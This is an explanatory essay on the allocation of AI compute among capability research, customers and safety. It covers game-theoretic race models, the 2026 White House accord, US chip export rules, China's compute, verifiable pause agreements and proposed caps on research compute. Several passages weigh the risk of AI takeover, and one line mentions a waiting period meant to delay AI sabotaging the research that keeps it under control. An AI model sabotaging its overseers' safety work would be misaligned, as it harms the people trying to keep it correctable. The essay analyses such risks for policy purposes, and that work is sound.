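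The results also depend on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If it is 25% instead of 75%, the best common rule is a research share of 0.72%, which implies a takeoff of about 48 months. Below roughly 12%, companies would put more than half of their compute into research even with no prize for speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. Those figures don't assume such a fast takeoff, but a company whose leaders believed them would hurry even without such a prize.

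Gan attributes most of the racing to the prize for speed, but by his own figures that split is partly arbitrary, because it depends on which cause is removed first. Companies choose 50% when there is a prize and each company counts only a third of the danger its own research adds. Without the prize, they choose 0.33%. If the prize remains but each company counts all of the danger it adds, they choose 3.1%. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule, while removing it second closes only 39%.

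### More companies in the race

With the contest fitted to three companies, each company would put 11% of its compute into research if there were only two, and 95% if there were four or five. The share rises because each added company is another rival to beat, and because each company then counts a smaller part of the total danger as its own.

This doesn't describe actual companies well. At least five well-equipped developers are competing, but OpenAI's research share fell to about half in 2025, even as Anthropic was catching up with it. Anthropic's share seems to have risen, but neither company is near 95%.

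The prediction also depends on how the model adds up danger across companies. Gan's main version keeps the total danger the same however many companies there are, as long as they all choose the same research share. In another version, each new company adds its own danger. The survival gain that would persuade a company to wait a month is then 8.25% with three companies, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Because a smaller gain would be enough to make them wait, each company would do slightly less research as more joined, though Gan finds that the total risk still rises.

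### Publishing what research finds

Gan's most surprising result is that open publication would slow companies to the pace of the common rule. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none could win the prize through research. Each company's research would also advance everyone's models, so the company would have to count the danger from all of those models.

AI companies don't publish like this. When they release a model's weights, they may not explain how they trained it, and they have usually had time to use the model themselves first. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on Anthropic's faster progress because it might help other developers. Gan acknowledges that delays and private research would bring back part of the race, and that foreign rivals could also use the findings.

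Another assumption makes progress under publication look slower than it might be. Gan averages the companies' research instead of adding it together, so three companies that share everything advance no faster than one working alone. If sharing saved them from repeating each other's experiments, devoting the same share of computing power to research would produce faster progress. Partial publication could then easily speed up the field, because companies would learn from their rivals and still have a reason to compete for discoveries they could keep secret.

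### When one company holds back

In Gan's calculation, if one of the three companies alone cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% and finish after 20 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve.

The company that held back would have about a 1% chance of winning the prize. Under Gan's payoff formula, its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth, even though it would be more likely to survive. Each rival's payoff would roughly double. For smaller cuts, Gan finds that rivals could slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize.

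Anthropic has been cautious about restraining itself alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, but wrote that limits on the pace of AI would need coordination across the industry. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

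In late November, Anthropic went further alone. It postponed pre-training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) ("I really hope Google crushes them") reports that OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the whole industry within hours. Proposing principles is different from cutting its own research, and it is too early to tell whether any rival has done that.

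If the training delay of about six weeks made Anthropic finish the takeoff period six weeks later, then by Gan's numbers the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74%, and Anthropic's odds of beating each rival would fall by about 11%. But the delay may not reduce Anthropic's research share, since the company could use the waiting chips for experiments. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) regards the 14-day wait as hopelessly small.

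Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Michael Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Investors may have liked the caution, or thought the delay would cost very little.

A leader's restraint could also affect rivals in ways that Gan leaves out. Amodei (2026) concedes in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) likewise argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. If they are right, a leader that slowed down would put less pressure on its rivals, though a rival that saw a chance to take the lead might still speed up.

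### The White House Accord

The industry's main joint response so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

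- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the whole system

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

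The accord doesn't limit research shares or speed. A company can pass every audit and still gain as much as before from finishing first, so Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to about 54% if the audits raised every company's safety share from 5% to 25%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be about 4%.

The risk stays high in that calculation partly because the companies race harder once they are safer. They raise their research share from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers, and no company could pay for its chips that way. If the companies instead took the extra safety compute from research and customers in proportion to what each had, research would fall to about 39% and the takeoff period would last a little over a month longer. Strict audits might slow the race slightly, but only if they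 required a lot of compute, and the accord doesn't say how much compute companies should use for safety.

Audits could also delay models that fail them, and companies could discuss a limit on speed at regular meetings, but Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. A later law that made the four layers compulsory would still let each company choose its own speed.

### What pulls compute back to customers

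Companies in Gan's model gain nothing from serving customers, which is the model's largest omission on the question of where chips go. Only the danger of catastrophe keeps them from giving customers' chips to research. Real companies need sales to pay for chips, and they compete for those sales. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which helped it buy a larger share of the world's compute. A company that turned customers away to do more research might soon have fewer chips for that research.

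OpenAI forecasts even more compute spending, about $750 billion through 2030, according to Parekh's *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (2026). Its annualised revenue in July was a little over $40 billion.

For a company that has to cover its compute bill from sales,

smallest possible customer share = 1 ÷ revenue per dollar of compute used for customers

Anthropic's accounts imply revenue of at least $6.70 per dollar of compute used to serve customers in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a company needs to use only 15% of its compute for customers to cover its whole compute bill. If competition cut the revenue to $3 per dollar, the share would rise to 33%, and at $1.50 it would be 67%. A price war could therefore take more compute away from research than any voluntary pledge has so far.

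Open-weight models make such a price war more likely, because anyone with enough chips can run them and sell access. Epoch AI thinks demand for models such as DeepSeek's, which are not far behind in quality, may be surging. A developer whose model is no better than an open-weight one can't charge much more than the cost of running it.

But lower-priced rivals also give a developer a reason to do more research, since it can keep its high prices only by staying ahead of them. The effect probably depends on the size of the lead. A company with a clearly better model can serve few customers at high prices and spend the proceeds on improving it, while a company that has fallen behind needs more research to catch up but has to use more of its compute serving customers to earn the same revenue.

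Investors can relieve that pressure for a while. On the day of the White House signing, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Thirty billion dollars is about 60% of what it expected to spend on compute in 2026. Investors who pay such prices are presumably betting on future leadership, which favours spending compute on research. If they come to doubt that leadership is worth so much, companies will have to rely more on their existing customers.

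The prize may also be less secure than Gan assumes. OpenAI started the boom with ChatGPT in 2022, but by September 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion, well ahead of OpenAI's July figure, though the two companies count revenue differently. Arriving first didn't settle the contest for customers. An early lead in AI that improves itself might last longer, and companies probably care most about that possibility.

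### If two companies pull ahead

OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing fleets have been growing faster than the world's. If the two pulled far ahead of the other companies, then in Gan's main version they would cut their research shares from 50% to 11% and take 27.7 months instead of 18. Gan also cites a paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts it towards speed. Concentrating the pool in fewer companies would then shift it away from speed.

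A race between two companies might not be so gentle. In Gan's 11% case, the third company's chips disappear. If the remaining two shared those chips and kept the same research share, the takeoff period would last about 25 months. In the version where each company brings its own danger, two companies would hurry almost as much as three, since the survival gain needed to justify a month's delay falls only from 8.25% to 7.5%.

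A head start could also matter more when only one rival is left. If its effect on the odds of winning were about 1.7 times as strong as Gan assumes, two companies would race as hard as three do under his assumption. And once the two used most of the world's chips, each could grow quickly only by outbidding the other. Keeping chips from the rival would then be another reason to buy them.

Two companies could monitor each other and agree on a limit more easily than a larger group could, provided neither could hide what it was doing. Gan cites a two-company model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which a high risk of disaster rules out perpetual racing, but hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. OpenAI and Anthropic both have strong unreleased models, so neither can judge the other's progress from its products.

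The other competitors may not stay behind. Google has more AI chips than either leader, Meta is spending heavily to catch up, and SpaceX can take back the chips it rents to Anthropic. As long as these companies can become competitive again, the two leaders have to worry about them as well as each other.

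## Where would governments send compute?

Countries compete over AI, as companies do. A government may fear that a foreign power will build stronger AI first and use it as a weapon. It may also want AI to help run its armed forces, protect its computer networks or reduce waiting times at the tax office. If the market doesn't allocate enough chips to the uses a government cares about most, the government can intervene.

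### Ways to redirect chips

The simplest way for a government to direct compute is to pay for it, either by building its own data centres, as the US Energy Department does for science, or by renting chips. In July 2025, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together, the four contracts are worth at most $800 million, less than 2% of what OpenAI alone expected to spend on compute in 2026.

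In an emergency, a government can order companies to serve it first. American presidents have used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies fill government orders before others, as with ventilators in 2020. A cloud company under such an order might have to move other customers' jobs off its chips.

Governments can subsidize chip production, which increases supply but doesn't control what the chips are used for. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip factories, and in 2024 China put 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) into the third phase of its national chip fund. Governments can also use export controls to limit which countries' companies can get chips. The most drastic step is to pool several companies' chips in one national project or take over the companies.

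| Tool | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Buying or building compute | In use | In use, partly through state-owned telecom companies |
| Priority orders | Available in law | Available in law, under a 2010 act on national mobilisation |
| Subsidies for chip-making | In use | In use |
| Export controls | In use on AI chips | In use on some materials, such as rare earths |
| Pooling or nationalising AI projects | Proposed | A forecast in the AI 2027 scenario |

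In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI.

So far, the United States has relied mainly on export controls and subsidies, which affect who has chips and how many there are. To shift compute between capability research and other work, it would have to buy far more compute, issue priority orders or pool the companies' chips.

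### The American rule on remote use

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia. A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

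According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points on the scale BIS uses for processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 points each. Data centres that share work as a single network count as one. Centres already over the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

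The 2024 training run in Dean's estimate (100,000 H100s for four months) would take about 44 years on 760 H100s. A Chinese company might still be able to rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. Those chips would not be useful for a large training run, but they could be enough to serve some customers, so the rule probably restricts training more than inference.

How much it restricts either one depends on how many licences BIS grants. American policy has both tightened and loosened. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China. One condition, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, is that the exports' combined processing performance can't exceed half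 that of the chips shipped to customers in the United States.

In May, BIS confirmed that its licence requirement also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Together, these rules let Washington loosen or tighten China's supply of American chips by granting or refusing individual licences.

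### Training or customers

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Suppose such a company has 100 chips, uses 60 for training and 40 to serve customers, and finishes a model every six months. Each model then takes 60 × 6 = 360 chip-months to train. If the company loses 40 chips, it has to choose how to split the remaining 60 between training and customers.

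| What the company does | Chips for training | Chips for customers | Months between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 60 | 40 | 6 |
| Keeps its release schedule | 60 | 0 | 6 |
| Cuts both in proportion | 36 | 24 | 10 |
| Splits what is left evenly | 30 | 30 | 12 |
| Keeps all its customers | 20 | 40 | 18 |

The company would have to give up all its sales to keep its schedule, while keeping all its customers would make its models fall further and further behind. The numbers in this example are invented, and Moonshot hasn't published its own split. Moonshot's expected delay suggests that it would cut training substantially rather than drop all its customers, though the sources don't specify how it would divide the loss.

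Chinese companies were already turning users away before the rule took effect. In July, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 because demand was close to the limit of its chips, according to Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. Existing subscribers kept their access, but many users found the model noticeably slower than its best American competitors. In November, DeepSeek reportedly set daily caps for free users, limited the length of their inputs and ended very long conversations, according to Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*. Those conversations are expensive to serve and bring in no fees, so it makes sense to cut them first.

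Moonshot also planned to publish K3's weights. A company short of compute can gain users this way without serving them all itself, but it gives up some of the revenue.

Chinese developers face obstacles besides access to chips. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. A source told The Business Times that the delay is partly due to OpenAI and Anthropic getting better at stopping competitors from training on their models' answers. The source added that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai has released a model with 750 billion parameters that it says performs as well as models about three or four times larger.

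The rented chips may not stay idle. The Business Times also reports that Asian data centres are sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand. If they succeed, the rule will have moved compute to American companies, which could choose whether to use it for research or for customers.

### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 14%, mainly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest estimate, with Chinese companies owning just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or chips rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly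 two million, or 10% of the world's compute.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on how much its AI services need. A colleague of its author counted chips instead, including access to Western cloud services, and got 2.7 million. Either figure is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The two researchers didn't share their numbers until both had finished, but the estimate from demand involves a good deal of guesswork.

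According to Yam News, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China had about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips were weaker models. The United States took 78% of the new compute in the first half of 2026, so its lead over China was still growing.

Rhodium Group expects China's capital spending on AI to double to $139 billion in 2026, but puts the Chinese build-out at only 15% to 20% of the American one (*Examining China's AI Financing*, 2026). A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Cottier's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026).

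Despite the shortage, some Chinese chips are underused. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, attributes this to incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between chip owners and the people who need chips. Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, told a conference in November that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time" (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, 2026). A company that needs top-end Nvidia chips for a training run gets little help from idle older ones in another province.

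### If China pooled its chips

AI 2027 describes a scenario in which China's share of the world's compute stays at around 12%, but the government gathers that compute into a single project and gives 90% of it to AGI development. Dean estimates that in late 2024 only about 20% of the compute China used went to that purpose. Moving from 20% to 90% would multiply the compute for AGI development by 4.5 without adding any chips.

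Dean expects the world to have 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, so China's project would have about 11 million. The leading American company would have 15 to 20 million, but would use some of them to serve customers. A country with an eighth of the world's compute could therefore come close to the leading company by concentrating it.

The same arithmetic works on today's figures. If China had two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a project using 90% of them would have 1.8 million, slightly more than OpenAI's whole fleet and twice what OpenAI was using for research. The United States could match that project with 10% to 13% of its own compute. The lower figure assumes an American advantage of nine to one, from Parrack (2026), *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and the higher assumes seven to one, from Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. But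 somebody would have to combine the chips of competing companies, and Parrack considers the objection that China might manage this when the United States couldn't.

The arithmetic also understates how hard pooling would be, because chips from Huawei and Nvidia run different software and many are in the wrong place for a large training run. Everyone else in China would have to share the remaining 200,000 H100-equivalents, and DeepSeek and Moonshot are already limiting their users.

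The state-owned company China Telecom forecasts that inference will make up 80% of China's compute market by 2029, according to Stan (2026), in *China's AI industry is moving from models to agents*. Even if some of that inference served research, the forecast is hard to reconcile with the scenario, in which 90% of the country's compute goes to AGI development, unless the government took chips away from many paying users.

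### National security and everything else

The security argument for putting capability research first rests on the fear of falling behind a rival. A country with much stronger AI might break into its rival's computer systems, design better weapons or out-plan its generals. If AI also speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow until the rival can't catch up. On this view, a chip does more for national defence when it is used to design the next model than when it does staff work today, because the next model will do all that work better. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) similarly argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only "a narrow window to pull ahead".

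Parrack thinks America's ninefold advantage in compute matters more than a research lead of a few months. More compute means more AI researchers and experiments, but also more AI workers across the economy and, if needed, in the military. A country with the best model can still lose ground to a rival that uses a slightly worse one more widely.

Defence and cyber security also have deadlines that research doesn't. An army in a crisis needs its plans this week. When a new model can find flaws in software, defenders need to search their own systems with an equally capable model before attackers do, and repeat the search with each new model. Capability research therefore creates some of the demand that competes with it for compute. Public services are less urgent, but voters notice them, and a government that asked people to accept worse schools and hospitals for a secret AI project might soon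 lose office.

These uses compete more sharply the more compute each AI worker needs. If one H100-equivalent could run ten AI workers, 100,000 AI security analysts would take 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of China's two million. A government could easily supply that and still put most of its chips into research. If each analyst needed 100 times as much inference compute, they would take half of the country's total, and the government would face a hard choice between security and research.

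### Slowing down with a foreign rival

The security argument also makes it harder for a country to slow down alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign follower, six months behind, to its model of the takeoff period. Without a foreign rival, the common rule that worked best for three companies was a research share of 0.06%. If the companies followed that rule in the model with a foreign follower, the follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months.

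The leader has to keep about 0.85% of its compute in capability research to stay ahead until the end of the takeoff period. A share of 2.5% best balances survival against delay, but the chance of a global catastrophe is still 57% because the follower keeps racing. A government that thinks the race is dangerous would therefore still want some capability research, unless its rival agreed to stop too. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) similarly argues that a country thinking of slowing down needs to get serious about securing Chinese restraint.

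The follower in Gan's model advances in two ways:

follower's pace = its own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap each month

The last term is diffusion, the spread of know-how from the leader to the follower. It initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to learn from the leader as the gap shrinks, so a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up.

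Gan took both the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's worked example and calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent, so the 12 months is not his own finding. The lag is at the low end of the six to nine months that Wang gives for China.

### Why an agreement might run out

If both countries pause capability research but keep adding chips, the capability gap between them stays the same while their compute grows. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, close to the seven months Emberson finds for the world's stock. A follower that secretly restarts its research later in the pause therefore has more compute and needs less time to catch up, which leaves the leader less time to find out and respond.

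Gan then asks when both countries would keep to the agreement. He gives each of them the same payoffs:

- 2.5 if both pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 3.2 for advancing secretly while the other never responds
- 0.6 for waiting while the other advances

A country that is tempted to cheat has to consider the chance, p, that the other will catch it in time and restart the race. Cheating doesn't pay if

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5

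which means p has to be at least 32%. Inspectors don't need to be very good to make cheating a bad bet, although a country that cheated anyway would still get away with it about two times in three.

As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have less time to find a secret project, so keeping p at 32% takes more monitoring. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so it won't spend more than that on monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, monitoring reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months.

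| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70, less than the 1.0 from racing | No |

The catch-up time shrinks because compute grows, but the date depends on numbers Gan chose. He carries over assumptions from his takeoff model and adds his own values for the payoffs and the cost of monitoring. He also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that response time also shrinks, the agreement may last only 12.4 months.

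The date is sensitive to other inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the countries never agree. If the leader needs two months to restart its research after finding a secret project, the date falls to month 10.9. A promise by both countries to do the same safety research, which inspectors would also have to verify, would extend the agreement to month 25.5.

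The payoffs also assume less danger than the rest of Gan's model, in which a race between the two countries has an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race, and the follower would know it. The leader's threat to restart the race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous. With the 80% risk, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

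A more basic assumption is that overtaking a paused leader is worth a great deal. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause does overtake the leader. But the leader has much more research capacity, so once it restarts, it still finishes the takeoff period first, in month 39.6. The follower's secret advance is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do something important, such as disabling the leader's data centres.

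Countries with similar amounts of compute would find it harder to reach an agreement. If the follower had as much research capacity as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at Gan's monitoring cost. By this logic, America's lead in chips makes a pause easier to sustain, and export controls help preserve that lead.

Chip restrictions may not be the strongest way to buy time, though. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months to the 12-month catch-up time, while halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. If Gan's estimate of diffusion is roughly right, stopping rivals from copying models could matter more than slowing their purchases of chips. Z.ai's delay is at least consistent with this, since its source blamed both.

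### Plan A

Gan's main target is Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. As he describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Training runs take place only in audited clusters, and each country opens its research to the other.

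The pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. If compute kept doubling every six months, each country would have 1,024 times as much at the end as at the start. A secret project with 0.1% of a country's chips would then have as much compute as the whole country had when the pause began. Inspectors would have to detect secret projects that used ever smaller shares of the chips, unless the two countries also limited chip production.

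Gan's example starts the pause when AI can automate machine learning engineering, well before the level at which Plan A would stop, so his 18.9 months isn't a forecast of when Plan A would fail. By 2035, AI might also make inspections much cheaper, or chip production might have slowed. But the two governments would need a change like one of these, because the same chips that could be used to cure diseases or do paperwork during the pause could also be used to restart the race.

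## Could compute be moved away from capability research on purpose?

A deal between states, such as Plan A, would need inspectors in both countries. AI companies could take the smaller step of limiting the share of their compute that goes to capability research, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. The chips would keep running, but more of them would be used to serve customers or for safety work. Supporters call slowing AI without stopping it "pacing", though Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what that means in practice.

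### Publishing the split, then changing it

The most concrete version is the November 2026 proposal by Dean and Larsen. It has four steps before any cap:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what kind of chip and for how many hours.
2. AI classifiers and staff sort the jobs into capability research and everything else.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't count as capability research.
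4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

The company then moves compute out of capability research. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with two splits.

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer traffic the company later trains on | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
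| Idle | 7% | 7% |

These splits are illustrative. Excluding customer traffic, capability research takes 64% of compute in the first split and 19% in the second. The first split is plausible for a company like Anthropic, where paying customers accounted for at most 27% of compute spending in early 2026. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025, so it would have less to move away from capability research.

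### How much time a cap would buy

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. A cap that began later would cause a shorter delay, because there would be less progress left to slow. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, where both work, expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. The estimate also depends on companies keeping to the cap.

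Gan's arrival formula gives a shorter delay than Dean and Larsen's one year. A company completes the takeoff period in 18 months if half of its compute goes to capability research, and in about 25.4 months if 15% does, a delay of 7.4 months. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, since Gan starts counting only when AI can automate software engineering. Both also depend on how fast chips arrive. If a company's compute doubled every year instead of every six months, the delay under Gan's equations would be 11.5 months, close to Dean and Larsen's estimate.

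Either way, the delay is smaller than the cut. Going from 50% to 15% removes 70% of a company's research compute but makes the takeoff period only 41% longer, partly because of diminishing returns. In Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so 30% of the compute still gives 55% of the pace. The formula Tadepalli uses gives a similar 58% for software progress, if the company keeps all its researchers.

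With compute doubling every six months, a capped company is back to its old amount of research compute after about ten months. Gan (2026) argues in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a company that starts a year late can follow the full-speed path exactly, one year behind, with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

A cap could slow research more once AI agents do most of the work. Dean and Larsen would count the chips that run those agents as capability research, so a cap would reduce research labour as well as experiments. If both fell to 30% of their previous level, software progress in Tadepalli's formula would also fall to 30%, compared with 58% if only experiments fell that far.

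A short cap would achieve very little. By Gan's equations, a company that kept research at 15% for a year and then went back to 50% would finish in 20.6 months, less than three months late. Dean and Larsen say even a year's delay would most likely be insufficient to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable, such as Plan A.

### Why cap research and not just training runs

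Postponing large training runs would be simpler, since they are easier to spot than thousands of small experiments. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that this would work badly because researchers would keep finding better methods in the meantime. The unused improvements would accumulate and could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when the next training run went ahead. A rival could also steal the improvements.

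Anthropic postponed a pretraining run by six weeks and waited 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, which makes it a useful test case. Amodei has suggested a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026) models the delay from each of these three measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
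| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff period | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months until the same two points |

Lifland says that the 60- to 90-day figures are very uncertain and that the model probably slightly underestimates the effect of postponing pretraining. Still, six weeks without pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days because the rest of the research continues.

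A cap takes away compute immediately, while a waiting period makes researchers use older AI, which matters most when AI does most of the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had earlier suggested a much longer wait, perhaps nine months, which it says would delay the point at which AI could sabotage the research meant to keep it under control.

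Caps also have support outside the AI Futures Project. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on research compute. It argues that there are significant downsides to the better-known alternatives, such as taxes on tokens, bans on new data centres and six-month pauses in training.

### Who should give up chips for safety

A cap on capability research doesn't specify how the company must use the freed chips. In Dean and Larsen's example, 32 of the 46 percentage points go to customers and only about seven to safety and other research. Gan describes another AI Futures Project proposal that sets minimum shares of 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. That leaves 5% for capability research, and the takeoff period would then last about 33 months.

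A company that wants to do more safety research can take chips from serving customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two options in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, starting from a company that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety.

Moving chips from customers to safety research immediately reduces the service customers get, but doesn't delay new capabilities. If the chips come from capability research instead, current customers are unaffected and better models arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time to learn before each more dangerous model appears. In Gan's main case, moving a chip to safety from capability research removes 25% more danger than moving one from customers.

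But the delay also makes customers wait longer for compute. When the takeoff period ends, the company no longer needs its chips for capability research and could use them to serve customers. Which source of safety compute is cheaper therefore depends on how much of the freed compute customers could eventually use.

| Customers' share of compute after the takeoff period | Danger removed per unit of lost service, if customers give up chips | The same, if capability research does | Cheaper source |
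|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 63.5% | 0.084 | 0.084 | Equal |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

In the first row, customers can use all the chips taken from research. In the last row, they can't use any of them, perhaps because the chips are in data centres that the company built for training.

The answer changes for a company that already devotes a large share of its compute to research, because a small cut then causes little delay. Above a research share of about 64%, the company loses less by taking chips from capability research than from customers, even if customers could use every freed chip. Gan points out that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But that figure includes free users and office work, so research alone could be below 64%, and the company might then lose less by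 taking chips from customers.

Gan then calculates what extra safety research could achieve if customers gave up 11.5% of the value of their service during the takeoff period. He has that value rise with the square root of customers' compute, so

share of service lost = 1 − √(new customer share ÷ old customer share)

Cutting customers' share of compute from 45% to 35.2% reduces their service by 11.5% and raises safety's share from 5% to 14.8%. If the company does more of this safety work early, when the knowledge can protect against everything that follows, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Letting the company cut capability research as well lowers that chance by less than one additional percentage point.

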